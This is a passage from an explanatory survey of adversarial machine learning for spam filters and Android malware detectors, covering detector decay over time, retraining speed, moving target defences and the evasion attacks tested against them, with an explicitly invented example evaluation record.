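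$$P(\mathbf{x}'\mid +)=\sum_{\mathbf{x}} P(\mathbf{x}\to\mathbf{x}'\mid \mathbf{x},+)\,P(\mathbf{x}\mid +)$$

The adjusted filter of 2004 used the same sum with weights of only 0 or 1, because it took the spammer's reply as certain.

On Ling-Spam, when a spammer could add up to two words, naive Bayes missed all the spam and the new filter missed 5.7 per cent. Both blocked about 4 per cent of legitimate mail. In a test on other mail, the new filter performed better than one built on known payoffs when the simulated spammers' beliefs about the filter differed from what the defender expected. When the spammers behaved as expected, allowing for too much uncertainty made the new filter perform worse.

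The defender's distributions were centred on the spammer's true gains and costs, so these results don't show what happens when a defender badly misjudges what attackers want. They also cover only one round. In repeated play, the defender could learn about the attacker from earlier rounds, but Naveiro and colleagues leave that to later work.

### How real spam and malware change

*"In vivo" spam filtering* (Fawcett, 2003) examined the spam one recipient collected throughout 2002. The spam averaged 146 messages a week, with a standard deviation of 55. Words from a Nigerian money-transfer scam surged in one week, and "christmas" did near the end of the year. These changes would probably have happened whichever filters were running.

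Other changes were responses to filters. Early filters looked for stock subject lines, and later ones scanned the body for words such as "viagra". Spammers began breaking up such words with punctuation or HTML comments. Some filters then removed these insertions before scanning and counted them as evidence of spam, so the trick began to raise a message's spam score instead of lowering it. Fawcett documents the tricks but not how long each one worked.

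In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) measured the decline more systematically for malware detectors, using 259,230 Android apps, about a tenth of them malicious. They trained detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 to 2018. The detectors included DREBIN, a linear classifier, and a neural network that used the same features. Many earlier studies had mixed apps from different years, so a detector could learn from malware that appeared after the apps it was tested on. Using the correct time order and a realistic share of malware reduced measured performance by up to 50 per cent.

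Kan and colleagues summarize the decline with a measure called AUT, the area under the curve of performance against time. If $f(k)$ is the detector's performance in month $k$ of $N$, then

$$\mathrm{AUT}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f(k)+f(k+1)}{2}$$

A detector that scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in successive months has the same AUT, 0.7, as one that scores 0.7 every month. The first is better for a defender who can retrain monthly. An earlier version of the work, *TESSERACT* (2018), suggested using the slope of the decline to distinguish detectors with similar AUTs.

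A curve of detector performance against time does not measure attacker effort, because it also falls when legitimate apps change and can't show how much of the fall comes from attackers responding to detectors. The labels hide some of the attackers' successes too. Kan and colleagues labelled an app harmless if no antivirus engine flagged it, and malicious if at least four did. Malware that evaded every engine was therefore labelled harmless, and a detector that missed it was scored as correct.

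Recent work extends these tests. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) is about how to assemble suitable datasets. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) describe each app with several kinds of features and test detectors at increasing intervals after training. Agreement between the kinds of features declined over time. A defender might be able to use this decline as a warning that a detector is out of date, before reviewers have labelled any new malware.

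### How quickly retraining can restore detection

Lowd and Meek's spam filters recovered almost completely after retraining on examples of the attack, but someone first has to find and label those examples. *DRMD* (2025) cites estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google's app store, while an average company can review about 80 a day. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 use a new evasion method. Reviewers who pick 80 apps at random each day will find one that uses it about every six days, and will need about ten months to collect 50.

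Reviewers can save time by choosing the apps the classifier is least certain about, a method called active learning. But this can miss the best evasions, because an attacker who uses his whole budget produces apps that the classifier confidently passes, and reviewers have no reason to pick those.

*ADAPT* (2025) uses pseudo-labelling, in which the classifier's own verdicts on new files serve as training labels. It covers Windows and PDF malware as well as Android apps. Pseudo-labels reduce the need for reviewers, but a file that evades the classifier gets the wrong label, and retraining on it could reinforce the mistake.

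The benefit of faster retraining depends on how fast attackers work. Suppose they need $E$ days to evade each new version and the defender needs $R$ days to replace it. If the classifier catches a share $D_0$ of malicious inputs before the evasion and $D_1$ after it, the long-run average is

$$\bar D=\frac{E D_0+R D_1}{E+R}$$

With $E=10$, $R=5$, $D_0=95$ per cent and $D_1=20$ per cent, the average is 70 per cent. Halving the retraining time $R$ raises it to 80 per cent, and so does doubling $E$, the time attackers need to find an evasion. Fast retraining can also make attacks unprofitable. An evasion that costs $500 to find and earns $100 a day loses money if the defender blocks it in less than five days. But attackers can shorten $E$ by preparing their next method while the current one still works.

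### Switching between classifiers

A defender can also switch between several classifiers, which is called a moving target defence. Rashid and Such (2022) built such a system for malware, *StratDef*. They trained classifiers of several types, tested them against simulated attacks of different strengths, and kept either the best performers overall or the best of each type. The system picks one of these at random for each file, with probabilities that are equal, come from a Stackelberg game, or depend on how each classifier did in the simulations. Rashid and Such report that the system can raise accuracy by more than 50 per cent under the strongest attacks.

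In a simple case, a spam message gets past filter A after two particular word changes and past filter B after two others. If the defender picks a filter at random each time, a spammer who can change two words gets through half the time, whereas he would always get past filter A alone. With five attempts, he has a 97 per cent chance of getting through at least once. A spammer who can change four words can make both pairs of changes and always get through. If the defender instead blocked every message that either filter flagged, two changes would never be enough, but the defender would also block more legitimate mail.

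The attackers in the *StratDef* tests did not know which classifiers were in the pool. Some had the defender's training data and features, and others saw only verdicts. An attacker who knows that the defender switches between classifiers can look for one change that fools all of them.

In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) later tried something close to this on several switching defences. They did not tell the simulated attackers that the target switched, but in one strategy the attackers allowed for this by training surrogates of different types and submitting a file only if it fooled a set share of them, such as three-quarters. This raised the evasion rate by up to 50 per cent compared with older attacks, and attackers reached high rates after querying the target on 100 files or fewer. Attackers could also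 work out from the verdicts how a defence made its predictions and, in some cases, its settings.

These attacks altered lists of features, with checks meant to keep the malware working, so real attackers might find them harder to carry out. But an attacker who knew the whole pool could do at least as well as these partly informed ones, and a defender shouldn't expect to keep all of the gain measured against attackers unaware of the switching. A fair curve for a switching defence would be measured against an attacker who has every classifier and knows how likely each is to be used, with the number of attempts he gets stated.

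### What to record each time

A defender who repeats the evaluation after each retraining should keep the old filters and the old attacks. In this invented record, "words needed" means the number of changes that gets half the spam through:

| Filter | In service from | Words needed, attack version 1 | Words needed, attack version 2 | New labels for retraining | Days until the next known evasion |
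|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 January | 12 | 9 | – | 40 |
| 2 | 1 March | 30 | 14 | 500 | 18 |
| 3 | 28 March | 41 | 15 | 900 | 11 |

The third filter is more than three times as hard to evade as the first when tested with the old attack. With the new attack, the number of words needed rises only from 9 to 15, with almost no gain since the second filter. The new attack also evades the first filter with fewer words than the original test found, so the designer's original curve for that filter was too high. Each retraining has needed more labels than the last and has held attackers off for less time. The defender took ten days to respond to the first evasion and nine to respond to the second.

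The last column counts only the evasions that someone noticed. If nobody has found one after 60 days, the entry should be "at least 60 days without a known evasion". The defender should also have people check a random sample of the messages the filter lets through, on a fixed schedule. Otherwise, a filter may seem to last longer only because nobody was looking.
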